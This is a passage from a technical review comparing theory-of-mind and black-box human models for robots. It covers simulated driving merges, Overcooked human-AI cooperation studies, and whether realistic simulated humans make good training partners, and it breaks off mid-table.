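The researchers then changed the task because, when a robot approaches from behind, most wrong predictions still lead to the correct plan. This doesn't fit the January results perfectly, since the untrained learners ran into the other car and the quality of the model evidently mattered for some drivers. But it is a fair reason to want a task in which the robot must predict the driver's reaction to succeed.

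In the revised task, the road has three lanes and the robot starts in the middle one, ahead of the driver. The driver starts in the middle or left lane. Further on, two trucks occupy the middle and right lanes, so the robot must end up in the left lane. It can wait for the driver to pass and merge behind, which slows its progress, or it can merge in front and rely on the driver to slow down. Merging in front earns a higher reward if the driver slows down.

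The theory-of-mind learner and the networks were all first trained on data from a driver alone on the road. They could learn from this data to stay on the road, keep to a lane and drive at a reasonable speed, but it contained no reactions to another car. With only this training, the theory-of-mind robot merged in front of the driver, while the networks' robots waited for the driver to pass.

This is odd because the two kinds of model made very similar predictions at that stage. They differed in the gradients of those predictions, meaning how much the predicted behaviour changes when the robot changes its plan. A planner improves a plan by following gradients, so two models that make the same predictions in every recorded situation can still lead it to different plans.

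In the one-dimensional merge from the last section, the driver prefers speed v, the robot intrudes into the driver's lane by m, and k is the weight the driver puts on keeping a comfortable distance, with a true value of 1. Solitary driving supplies only cases in which m = 0 and the driver travels at v. A network fitted to such data predicts v, and because m never varied, the prediction's gradient with respect to m is close to zero. The robot therefore expects no benefit from intruding and stays where it is, with a reward of 0.

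The theory-of-mind model predicts a speed of v − km/(1 + k). At m = 0 this is also v, but the gradient is −k/(1 + k), which is negative for any positive k, so the robot intrudes by 2k/(1 + k). If the robot badly underestimates the driver's concern for distance and uses k = 0.25, it intrudes by 0.4 units instead of the ideal 1 and earns 0.32 out of a possible 0.5 against the real driver. Although the weight is wrong by a factor of four, the robot still earns nearly two thirds of the possible reward because the form of the model gives the gradient the correct sign.

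If k, the weight for avoiding collisions, were zero, the theory-of-mind robot would stay in its lane as well. Solitary driving contains no information about k, since there is no other car to avoid, and pre-training happened to produce a non-zero value. The researchers acknowledge that with a different starting point, and recordings that showed no influence of one car on another, the theory-of-mind learner would have done no better than the networks, and even on-policy data might not have improved its performance. Its lead at zero samples therefore came from assuming that people try to avoid collisions and from a starting weight that reflected this assumption. Few engineers would object to the assumption, but it gave the learner knowledge about drivers that the networks did not have.

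### Why the networks never tried the merge

In the off-policy recordings, a robot drove near the driver at constant speed, and the driver reacted mildly. The theory-of-mind learner could use these reactions to improve its weights and then predict how the same driver would respond to a car that cut in. The network could not extrapolate from mild to strong influence, so more recordings of the same kind didn't help.

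More surprisingly, the on-policy network did not improve either. At first it did not predict that the driver would yield, so the robot waited and merged behind. The new data therefore consisted of encounters in which the robot waited. The network learned to predict those encounters, but they did not include the driver's response to a robot merging in front, so the robot kept waiting. On-policy data covers only the situations that the robot's own behaviour leads to.

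Small random movements by the robot may solve the problem, but they can take a very long time to do so. In the one-dimensional merge, suppose that the driver's speed varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that we fit a straight line to speed against the intrusion m. The true slope is −0.5. If the intrusion varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 100 observations to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1. If it varies by only 0.05, because the robot merely drifts within its lane, it takes about 10,000. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the intrusion's standard deviation. Training a general network is much harder than fitting a straight line, because the network must also learn the shape of the response.

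When the idealised network's data came from a robot that merged as the best policy would, it reached the theory-of-mind learner's performance with about ten times as much data, so the network's capacity wasn't the obstacle. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers removed the limits on how hard the cars could accelerate and turn. PPO again needed several orders of magnitude more data and did not match the others. This may be partly because it explores by adding random noise to the controls, and a successful merge requires precision.

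The networks' failure matters less if it could have been avoided. The researchers accept that better exploration could fix the on-policy network without idealised data, though this would take more encounters and produce more bad ones. They also say that one could mix in suitable recordings of people interacting with people. That concession seems important, because drivers often cut in ahead of one another, so a large set of traffic recordings would contain many strong reactions. The off-policy network failed on recordings in which nobody merged. An engineer with recordings of real merges might find the gap much smaller, but neither version of the paper tests this.

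### Wrong predictions that lead to better plans

The revision repeats the tests with drivers who break the assumptions and adds an eighth driver, an aggressive one who wants to stay in front of autonomous cars. To create this driver, the researchers reversed the sign of the driver's cost for closeness and moved the centre of that cost to a spot ahead of the robot, so the driver is drawn to the place the robot is trying to reach. They designed this driver to make the theory-of-mind model as dangerous as possible. The ordinary networks had failed to learn the merge even with the original driver, so this comparison used either idealised data or data from a robot that planned as if the driver were the original one, with similar results.

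The theory-of-mind learner did better at first with all the altered drivers. Given enough data, the network matched it for most drivers but did not surpass it for any. For a few drivers, the robot's reward did not rise as the network received more data.

Some of these results arise because the short-sighted, panicking and bounded-controls drivers are slower than the original in this task, which makes it easier to merge ahead of them. A robot inclined to merge in front will succeed with them even though its model of them is wrong. When the robot came from behind, a slow or stationary driver was an obstacle, so the same modelling error can hurt the robot's performance in that manoeuvre.

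With the aggressive driver, a wrong prediction helped the robot. The theory-of-mind model overestimated how much this driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front. With the network's predictions, the robot had less reason to merge, and it earned less. The wrong prediction helped because the planner searches only near its current plan and looks only a few steps ahead, so it leaves out any benefit of a merge that comes later in the encounter.

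Suppose that merging gains the robot 1 point per step over a 20-step encounter, minus a one-time penalty of 3 points if the driver slows down and 8 if they don't. This driver won't slow down. A planner that looks five steps ahead and predicts this correctly weighs a gain of 5 against a penalty of 8, and waits. If it wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down, it weighs 5 against 3, and merges. Over the whole encounter, merging earns 20 − 8 = 12 points more than waiting. The wrong prediction leads to the better choice because the planner ignores gains after the fifth step and the human model underestimates the penalty, and these two errors cancel.

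The theory-of-mind model's errors won't necessarily offset the planner's short horizon. If the penalty for squeezing in were 25 points when the driver doesn't slow down, the same false prediction would lose the robot 5 points. A planner that looked 20 steps ahead would choose correctly in both cases with an accurate prediction, so it wouldn't need a false one. The researchers likewise warn that in other environments the model's errors might combine badly with a short horizon. They also note that the aggressive merge was right only under the reward function they had specified. On a road, cutting in on a driver who is determined to stay ahead could easily cause a crash.

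So the revision gives no general reason to believe that theory-of-mind models stay ahead with any amount of data. The planner limited the robot's performance, so the black-box network's predictions could improve without helping the robot.

### Meeting a different driver without retraining

Both versions also examine what happens when a robot learns from the original driver and then meets one of the altered ones, with no chance to learn again. This is closer to real driving, where a car keeps encountering drivers it hasn't learned from.

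In the January version, Swamy and colleagues found that every learner did worse with an altered driver than with the one it had trained on, and that larger alterations reduced performance more. The theory-of-mind model outperformed the on-policy network with all seven altered drivers, including the panicking one, for whom a retrained network would have done much better. They explain this by saying that a flexible network closely fits the particular situations in its training data, so its performance drops more when those situations change.

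In the revision, the theory-of-mind model again transferred better overall, and the idealised network took the on-policy network's place. With the three slower drivers, the theory-of-mind robot earned even more than with the original driver because merging became easier. The network predicted these drivers' behaviour poorly because their movements took it outside its training data. The theory-of-mind model also coped better with the aggressive and obstructed-view drivers. With the blind-spot-protective and lane-prediction drivers, both models performed as well as they had with the original driver.

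The theory-of-mind model's advantage in the January version seems more informative than its advantage in the merging task. In the January version, the robot lost reward by misjudging the driver, and it lost less with the theory-of-mind model. In the merging task, a robot that always cut in would also have gained from slow drivers, so part of the advantage there has little to do with understanding them.

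### What holds in both versions

| | Robot starts behind (January 2019) | Robot merges ahead (revision) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy network | Never learned to pass | Never learned to merge in front |
| On-policy network | Almost matched theory of mind, with about 100 times the data | Never learned to merge in front |
| Idealised network | Absent | Matched theory of mind, with about 10 times the data |
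| Model-free learning | Several orders of magnitude more data, lower reward | Several orders of magnitude more data, lower reward |
| Altered drivers for whom the network overtook | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Better transfer to altered drivers | Theory of mind | Theory of mind |
| Training runs per amount of data | 30, or 1 for model-free learning | 5, or 4 for model-free learning |

The factors of 100 and 10 measure different things, so the revision does not show that the gap shrank. The factor of 100 applies to a network that had to collect its own data, and the factor of 10 to a network given data that nobody could obtain in practice. The revised experiment gives no finite figure for a network that had to find the merge on its own.

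Three findings held when the task changed. With correct assumptions, the theory-of-mind learner needed at most a tenth as much data as any other learner that reached similar rewards. It could also use recordings from which the off-policy network failed to learn the manoeuvre. When data was scarce or the driver had changed, even a wrong theory of mind usually gave the robot better results than the network did.

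The claim that black-box learning eventually performs best is based only on the January version's results for three drivers. It is still the most plausible expectation for a planner without a short horizon.

All of this evidence comes from simulated drivers. The researchers wrote the original driver, chose the features and invented the ways people might differ from it. The altered drivers are also perfectly consistent, whereas a real person might panic one day and yield the next. Each version covers one manoeuvre with one kind of theory-of-mind model, and the revision averages over only five training runs for each amount of data. The comparison can show that a correct assumption can save a lot of data, but not how correct the usual assumption is.

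### The same kind of model on recorded traffic

No one seems to have published a repeat of the full comparison with real people, but several studies have tested parts of it on recordings of human drivers. The closest is *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021). They rebuilt the human model from the 2018 version of the driving planner and fitted it to drone recordings of German motorways. They estimated separate reward weights for every single lane change to the left in 57 recordings, 5,581 changes in all.

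The fitting procedure failed for 2,302 of them. The researchers put the other 3,279 modelled drivers in the situations used to fit their weights and gave them perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go. Every real driver had changed lanes safely. The modelled drivers changed lanes in 40.2% of cases, hit another vehicle in 26.7%, left the road in 15.0% and stayed in their lane in 18.1%. Those that changed lanes left smaller safety margins than the real drivers had. Their time gap to the car in front averaged 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for the real drivers.

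Many of the collisions had the kind of cause one would expect from the example of the pedestrian and the puddle. The model penalises closeness with a smooth bump of fixed shape around each car. A person who safely moves into a busy left lane enters the bump around a car there, and the fitting procedure can account for this only by giving closeness a low weight, as if the person cared little about it. The modelled driver then has little reason to avoid the slower car ahead and would still lose a few points by moving left, so it stays in its lane and runs into the car in front.

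This matters for the simulated comparison because the theory-of-mind learner there used the same kind of penalty, and that penalty let it merge with no interaction data. Siebinga and colleagues expect other reward-based models with distance-based penalties to have the same problem. They don't think changing the penalty's shape will fix it, and theirs was already much longer than it was wide. They recommend features from research on how people perceive risk, such as the time left before a collision.

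Their test was severe in some ways. The model looked only a fifth of a second ahead, and each set of weights came from a single lane change. More data per driver might help a little, but they trace the main faults to the features, which more data would not fix. They also did not test the model in a planner, where replanning might have made up for some of these errors. The study is strong evidence that the assumption can be badly wrong for real drivers, but because they fitted no network for comparison, it does not show whether a black-box model would have done better with the same recordings.

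Other researchers have made that comparison for simpler behaviour. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) models a driver who has beliefs about the road and preferences among possible states, and who acts to reach the preferred states and reduce uncertainty. The paper compares this model with two behaviour-cloning networks, which learn to copy recorded human actions. The data was 1,254 recordings of people following another car on a Chinese highway, just under five hours of driving in total.

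The structured model predicted a driver's next acceleration most accurately in the lanes that supplied the training data. In other lanes, with faster and lighter traffic, it was no better than the networks. When the models drove by themselves in simulation, the simpler network stayed closest to what people had done in both sets of lanes, and the structured model came second. Five hours of ordinary car-following is apparently enough data for a small network to perform about as well as the structured model. The car in front replayed a recording and could not react, so the test could not reveal the kind of advantage the structured model had in the merge.

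Wei and colleagues also found that their data could not separate what a driver wants from what the driver believes. A driver who follows closely may want a small gap or may believe the gap is about to grow, and the recordings fit both explanations equally well. The researchers had to add a preference for accurate beliefs to get sensible estimates. Adding more theory to the human model adds more quantities that behaviour alone cannot determine.

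The advantage of theory is clearer where data is scarcer. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, modelled pedestrians and drivers at a real crossing without signals. They assumed that both maximise a reward, but see imperfectly and cannot change speed at will. With a small set of recordings, this model reproduced the encounters more realistically than behaviour cloning did. The version with limits on both vision and movement did better than the versions with one or neither, so the saving in data came from modelling human limitations as well as reward maximisation.

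Emergencies are scarce even in a large data set. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* compared a structured model with a data-driven one in such situations.

According to this 2025 study, the data-driven model did not capture human behaviour well, probably because its training objective was too simple and its training data included too few critical scenarios. Models of the same type are remarkably accurate at predicting routine driving. The off-policy network in the merging task had a similar problem on a small scale, because its training data included plenty of driving but no strong reactions.

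### Whether better predictions make better drivers

The example of the aggressive driver raised the possibility that a robot can predict people better without acting any better. Research on larger driving systems has found similar problems. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports a substantial gap between how accurate a predictor is on fixed recordings and how well a car drives when using it. One reason to expect this gap is that recordings contain only what happened, whereas a planner needs predictions of what would happen if the car did something else. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) examines a related question about simulated people used to train robots.

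*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) tested a planner on a benchmark built from real driving data. The planner scored 93.80 with perfect predictions of the surrounding traffic, 92.84 when it assumed that every vehicle would keep a constant velocity, and 41.07 with no predictions. On this evidence, a car needs some prediction of the traffic around it, but a crude one works nearly as well as a perfect one.

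The other vehicles in that test, however, followed their paths whatever the car did, so the planner could gain nothing from understanding how a driver would respond. In the merging task, by contrast, the right plan works only because the driver responds. The benchmark therefore shows that much of ordinary driving doesn't need a sophisticated human model, but it doesn't test whether a car needs one to merge in dense traffic.

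Accurate predictions also seem to matter more when something is about to go wrong. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the internal predictions of trained driving networks. Replacing incorrect predictions about surrounding vehicles with correct ones often returned the networks' plans to a safe course. In near-collisions, the networks had attended to the critical vehicle too late.

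A theory-of-mind model also takes more computing time. In the simulations of *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning with the nested model took about four times as long as planning with a naive prediction of the driver's path. The researchers had the car switch between human models as it drove. Such a car can use the naive prediction on an open road and the nested model when its plan depends on how someone will react.

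## Learning to cook with a person: the Overcooked experiments

Swamy and colleagues compared different kinds of human model. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether a robot needs one at all. The obvious alternative was *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play needs no data from people, and it had produced programs that could compete with human experts at games such as Go and Dota. But it assumes that the other player will act as the agent itself would.

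The researchers tested this assumption in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players move chefs around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, and carry the soup to a serving counter. Both players get 20 points for each soup, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

### Opponents and partners

A small example shows why the assumption is safer with opponents than with partners. In the competitive game below, the robot gets the points and the person tries to keep its score low. In the cooperative game, both players get the points, and they have to walk around a narrow ring in the same direction. Option 1 is clockwise and option 2 is anticlockwise.

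| | Person picks 1 | Person picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive game, robot picks 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Competitive game, robot picks 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Cooperative game, robot picks 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Cooperative game, robot picks 2 | 0 | 10 |

A perfect opponent always picks 1, so a robot that assumes perfect play also picks 1 and expects 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the robot gets 7 points. It could have gotten 8 by predicting the blunder, but wrongly assuming perfect play never leaves it with less than the 3 points it expected.

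The cooperative game has two equally good conventions, and a robot that assumes an optimal partner still cannot tell which one to follow. An agent trained by self-play settles on one by chance. It scores 10 in training, where its copies follow the same convention, but 0 with a person who follows the other, even though neither player has made a mistake. Human error adds to the problem. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the robot goes for 8 points that depend on its partner's help, but the partner chooses badly and both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

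Suppose that nine in ten people walk clockwise. If self-play is equally likely to settle on either direction, the robot it trains averages 5 points with people. A robot that watches one person and copies their direction averages 8.2. A robot that waits to see which way its partner turns loses one point by waiting, but gets 9 with everybody. So a robot can improve either by learning what people usually do or by learning to adapt, and much of the later research is about which matters more.

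### Training with a copy of human players

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and discarded the very poor games.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Human games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The players block each other unless they circle the same way | 16 |
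| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around it | 15 |

Each game lasted about 1,200 steps. At the speed of the later user study, that adds up to less than four hours of play.

The researchers then used behaviour cloning to train a black-box human model to copy the recorded actions. Because they had so little data, they gave the network 64 hand-designed features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. They trained two clones for each kitchen, each on a different half of the games. One served as the robot's training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

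The robot learned its policy with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from the driving comparison, and treated the clone as part of the environment. In most kitchens it began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking.

The main baselines were an agent trained by self-play and one trained in a population of three agents learning together. Both scored very well with partners of their own kind, but with the test clone they struggled even to match the training clone's score with that same partner. The clone-trained agent did much better and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the test clone itself.

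Carroll and colleagues also tested planning in the two kitchens where it was computationally feasible. A planner with an exact model of the test clone did well, but one that used the training clone as its model often got stuck in a loop with the test clone and scored little or nothing. The loops persisted because the researchers had removed all randomness from the clones to make planning feasible. A slightly wrong human model could therefore be worse for the planner than no human model.

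### Sixty people in the kitchen

In the user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent outscored both other agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better one in the other two. Overall, it beat self-play (p = 0.01) and the population of three (p < 0.01), but by less than in simulation. These results exclude 41 games that were incomplete or in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). This weakens the result somewhat, since people will also get in a household robot's way.

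The self-play agent failed in much the same way as in the ring example. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, it kept moving in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way. Real players learned to work around these habits, which the clone could not do, and this probably raised the self-play agent's scores with them.

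A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with one exposes the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this, rather than the clone's resemblance to people, explained the benefit. They thought it unlikely because the agent from the population of three had the same problems as the self-play agent. But three agents that learn together may not be very different from one another.

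### Many partners and no human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a much more varied set of partners. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights, so they could settle on different conventions. They kept three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then learned to cook with partners drawn at random from these 96 snapshots. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting. The researchers call this method fictitious co-play.

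Training with unskilled partners more than doubled the number of dishes the new agent delivered. Paired with a clone of human players, it delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game. When the researchers left the untrained and half-trained snapshots out of training, it delivered 4.7, although it still had 32 partners. An agent trained with a population of four and all their snapshots delivered 8.4. Agents trained only with experts seem unprepared for partners who stand still or waste time, and the people in the study spent much of the game standing still.

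In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams that included the co-play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a clone-trained agent or a self-play agent (p < 0.001 for both). People also preferred the co-play agent to the clone-trained agent, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.047). As in the earlier study, the clone-trained agent outscored the self-play agent.

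This is good evidence that an agent can learn to cooperate with people in a simple game without observing any. It is weaker evidence that human data is inferior, because the clone it was compared with learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen. The co-play agent also needed far more simulated experience. The 33 training runs of a billion steps each add up to about 200 years of play at the study's five steps per second. That much simulation is practical in a grid world with known rules, but would be much harder for a robot working in a real kitchen.

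The method also assumes that the person wants what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. All the self-play partners therefore make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the co-play agent ruins it. The paper adds partners with other preferences, including ones that lower the score. This brings back an assumption about people's goals, since somebody has to choose the partners' preferences.

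### Generating new partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to combine both approaches. Their method, GAMMA, learns from recorded games, which can come from people or from simulated agents. One network, the encoder, summarises a player's style in a game as a list of 16 numbers, z. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximises

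E[Σ log p(action | z, past)] − w · KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight w, keeps the encoder's estimates of z close to a standard normal distribution. The researchers can then draw a random z from that distribution, and the decoder will play as a partner who may not resemble anyone in the data. The robot trains with a newly drawn partner in every game.

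To make these partners more like people, the researchers trained the networks on 100,000 simulated games, adjusted them with a few dozen human games, and sampled z from near the human players' average. The human games indicate which part of the variety in the simulated games is relevant.

In the study, 80 people played with nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version with both onion and tomato soup. Three of the agents trained directly with simulated populations. CoMeDi and MEP are methods for making such populations more varied than those of fictitious co-play.

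| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, alone / with GAMMA | Two-soup kitchen, alone / with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 / 58 | 34 / 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 / 72 | 27 / 35 |
| MEP | 76 / 81 | 64 / 88 |
| Human games | 54 / 60 | 85 / 78 |
| MEP and human games | – / 91 | – / 93 |

GAMMA raised the average score for every simulated population, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant. It helped in only one kitchen when it used human games alone. Combining simulated and human games produced the highest scores in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report gains of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods, but the gains calculated from their scores are 20% and 9%, and the second is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). So in the harder kitchen, a simple clone trained on 38 short human games did about as well as the best method.

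The clone-trained agent also scored at least twice as high as the co-play agent in both kitchens, whereas Strouse and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Liang and colleagues put the co-play agent at a disadvantage by using 8 agents for co-play instead of 32, but in the earlier tests that reduction lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1, so it probably does not explain the whole gap. The ranking seems to depend heavily on the kitchen and on how well each group implemented the competing methods.

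CoMeDi's results also varied by kitchen. In the user study of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced it, CoMeDi was the only method to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). In the two-soup kitchen it came last, because its simulated partners never learned to use tomatoes. GAMMA could not fix this, because its generated partners are based on the games it learns from.

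### Tests for unusual situations

An average score can hide rare but serious failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed a method from software engineering and wrote small tests in which the right action is obvious. In one test, a finished soup is on a counter, and the agent should deliver it. In another, the agent is blocking its partner and should move. In a third, the partner has stopped playing, and the agent should take over the work. The agent needs memory to detect this last case, because a partner who has left the keyboard looks at first like one who is thinking.

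The researchers also wrote a theory-of-mind model of a cook. It lists the outstanding tasks, chooses one and walks towards it. It picks each move by the noisily rational formula. Other parameters set how far ahead it plans, how often it pauses and whether it takes its partner into account. When the researchers fitted these parameters to human games, the model itself passed far more tests than the best clones.

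| Human model | Unusual states | Unusual partners | Unusual partners, memory useful | Average score with other partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best behaviour clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The average scores are similar, but the clone usually fails when something unexpected is on the counter, because a handful of games contains few examples of such situations. The structured model can compute what to do from the list of tasks. The pedestrian model in the first section had the same advantage at a spot where it had no data.

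The agents that trained with these models benefited much less. Training with one theory-of-mind partner made an agent better at handling unusual states than training with one clone, but the difference disappeared when the training games started from situations in human recordings. On the other measures, the theory-of-mind partner was no better and sometimes worse. A population of 20 clones was better than one clone, but 20 theory-of-mind partners were generally no better than one. The researchers suspect that the 20 were too different for the agent to learn to cook with all of them. The best results came from a mixture of ten clones and ten theory-of-mind partners, but no trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests.

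All the test partners were simulated. The researchers first tried testing with people, but would have needed a huge sample to see any effect because players differed so much. The tests show that the agents fail in situations people would find easy, but not how often those situations arise with real players.

### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Starting agents in more varied situations helped in these tests, and later work extended the idea. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most of self-play's failures in the original game to the narrow range of situations agents see in training, and concludes that the game is a poor benchmark for cooperation with strangers. If so, an agent may fail with a person simply because it never saw an onion on a particular counter during training.

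Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if an agent had to learn many kitchens, since habits that depend on one layout would no longer be useful. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ layouts. A single agent trained by self-play across these kitchens, without human data, scored higher with real people than agents trained with a population of partners. This is the strongest evidence so far for the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely.

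Training in varied kitchens reduces the problem of conventions but does not remove it. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simple task in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals, much as two cooks must agree on a direction around the ring. The agent trained by self-play on many maps coped with new maps but did worse with new partners. When both the map and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with a population of partners across many maps.

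The latter agent also learned to predict the next state of the game. That state depends partly on the partner's actions, so predicting it well requires learning something about the partner. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's internal representation contained information about the partner's skill, so it had in effect learned a black-box partner model.

Seventy-three people then played Overcooked with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The agent that had trained with varied partners and varied kitchens scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. It had never encountered either kitchen, whereas four of the other five agents had trained in them. The results show that combining varied kitchens with varied partners works well. They do not show whether adding human data would help, because the study included no agent trained on human games, such as the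 clone-trained agent or the best version of GAMMA.

A smaller study of 40 people in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found that practice with varied and imperfect partners carried over to people, which supports Strouse and colleagues' finding about unskilled partners.

In most of these experiments, the training partners keep a fixed policy, while people change theirs as they play. In the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people developed shared strategies and improved from game to game, while the scores of teams pairing a person with an AI agent stayed about the same. The people in those mixed teams increasingly delivered the dishes and left the onions to the agent, but this had no observable effect on the result. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's scores with AI partners rose with practice. Half of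 their players called themselves novices at Overcooked, so some of that improvement may have come from learning the game rather than the partner.

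## Realistic human models and useful human models

Some of the most useful simulated partners for training the Overcooked agents stood still or played badly. Engineers choosing a human model, however, usually look for the one that behaves most like real people. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (October 2026), Jiang, Kulic, Burke and Carreno-Medrano tested whether this is a good way to choose. They measured how closely each of 14 human models resembled people and how well a robot performed after training with it.

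### Eight drivers and six givers

The driving data came from drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. The researchers fitted the training models to 40 of the 60 recordings and a second set of models, used only for testing, to the other 20.

Three of the eight drivers follow formulas from traffic engineering. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

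a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v is the current speed and v₀ is the driver's desired speed. The gap to the car in front is s, and s\* is the driver's desired gap, which grows when the driver is closing in on that car. These parameters describe preferences, as in a theory-of-mind model, but the driver reacts by formula and does not plan. In the Gipps and Krauß models, the driver instead picks a speed from which they could still avoid hitting the car ahead.

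Three more drivers are neural networks trained to copy recorded actions. The simplest outputs a single action, a mixture network gives probabilities for several kinds of action, and an attention network also uses the last few moments of driving. The last two drivers accelerate and steer at random, one more wildly than the other.

In the second task, a person hands the robot an object. The data was 1,281 recorded hand movements from 12 pairs of people, again split between training and test models. Three of the simulated givers ignore the robot and follow a straight line, an arc of an ellipse, or a dynamic movement primitive (DMP), which is a path whose shape comes from the recordings. The other three are networks that react to the robot's hand. The simulation treats both hands as points in space, and the robot succeeds by getting within 20 cm of the giver.

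The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy with each model, keeping the settings the same within each task. They then tested every policy with every test model. They defined a training model's usefulness as the average reward its policy earned across those tests.

### When a crash-prone driver looks human

One common measure of realism is the *Fréchet distance*, which compares the mean and spread of two sets of data. For a single quantity it is

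(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The human drivers averaged 31.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 5.3. The mixture network's cars averaged 31.3 with a standard deviation of 5.2, a distance of about 0.03 from the human speeds. The IDM cars averaged 28.1 with a standard deviation of 2.6, a distance of about 16. The network matched human speeds far more closely than IDM did, but its crash rate was 49%, compared with 0.06% for IDM.

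Jiang and colleagues applied the Fréchet distance to summaries of whole trajectories. They made some summaries with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most, and others with a network trained to compress trajectories. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human and simulated behaviour on features such as speed and the gap to the car ahead.

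| Driver model | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road | Average divergence from human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simple network | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Mixture network | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Attention network | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Random, wilder steering | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

By this average, both random drivers score as more realistic than any of the three that almost never crash. This is partly because the divergence heavily penalises a model that gives low probability to something people do, but only lightly penalises one that also does things people never do. A random driver covers a wide range of speeds and gaps, including those of human drivers. In the driving task, the study therefore partly shows that these metrics measure realism poorly, which is different from showing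 that realism is unhelpful.

### Choosing a training model by its realism score

To test each metric as a guide, the researchers took the model it rated most realistic and calculated the *regret* of training with that model:

regret = (R_best − R_chosen) / (R_best − R_worst)

R is the average test reward. A regret of 0 means the metric led to the best available training model, and 1 means it led to the worst.

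| Metric | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, principal components | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, compression network | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, principal components | Mostly 0.01, but 0.85 with three components | 0.07 |
| Density, compression network | Mostly 0.44 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Divergence averaged over features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Density measures how many simulated trajectories fall close to real ones. With principal components, it came closest to working in both tasks, but changing one setting switched its choice from nearly the best driver to one of the worst. The Fréchet distance was also sensitive to settings in driving. In one case, widening the compression network's hidden layers from 64 to 256 units raised its regret from 0.00 to 0.61, although the drivers and their trajectories were the same. The metric was meant to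 spare engineers from training and testing the policies, but they would have to do both to find out which settings work.

The handover results cast more doubt on the idea that realism is a good guide. The researchers thought the DMP giver looked human, and its Fréchet distance also indicated humanlike motion. Readers can match most of the regrets to a giver because the published scores show which giver did best on each metric.

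| Giver model | Reacts to the robot | Average divergence from human movement | Regret as a training model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture network | Yes | 2.10 | 0.00 |
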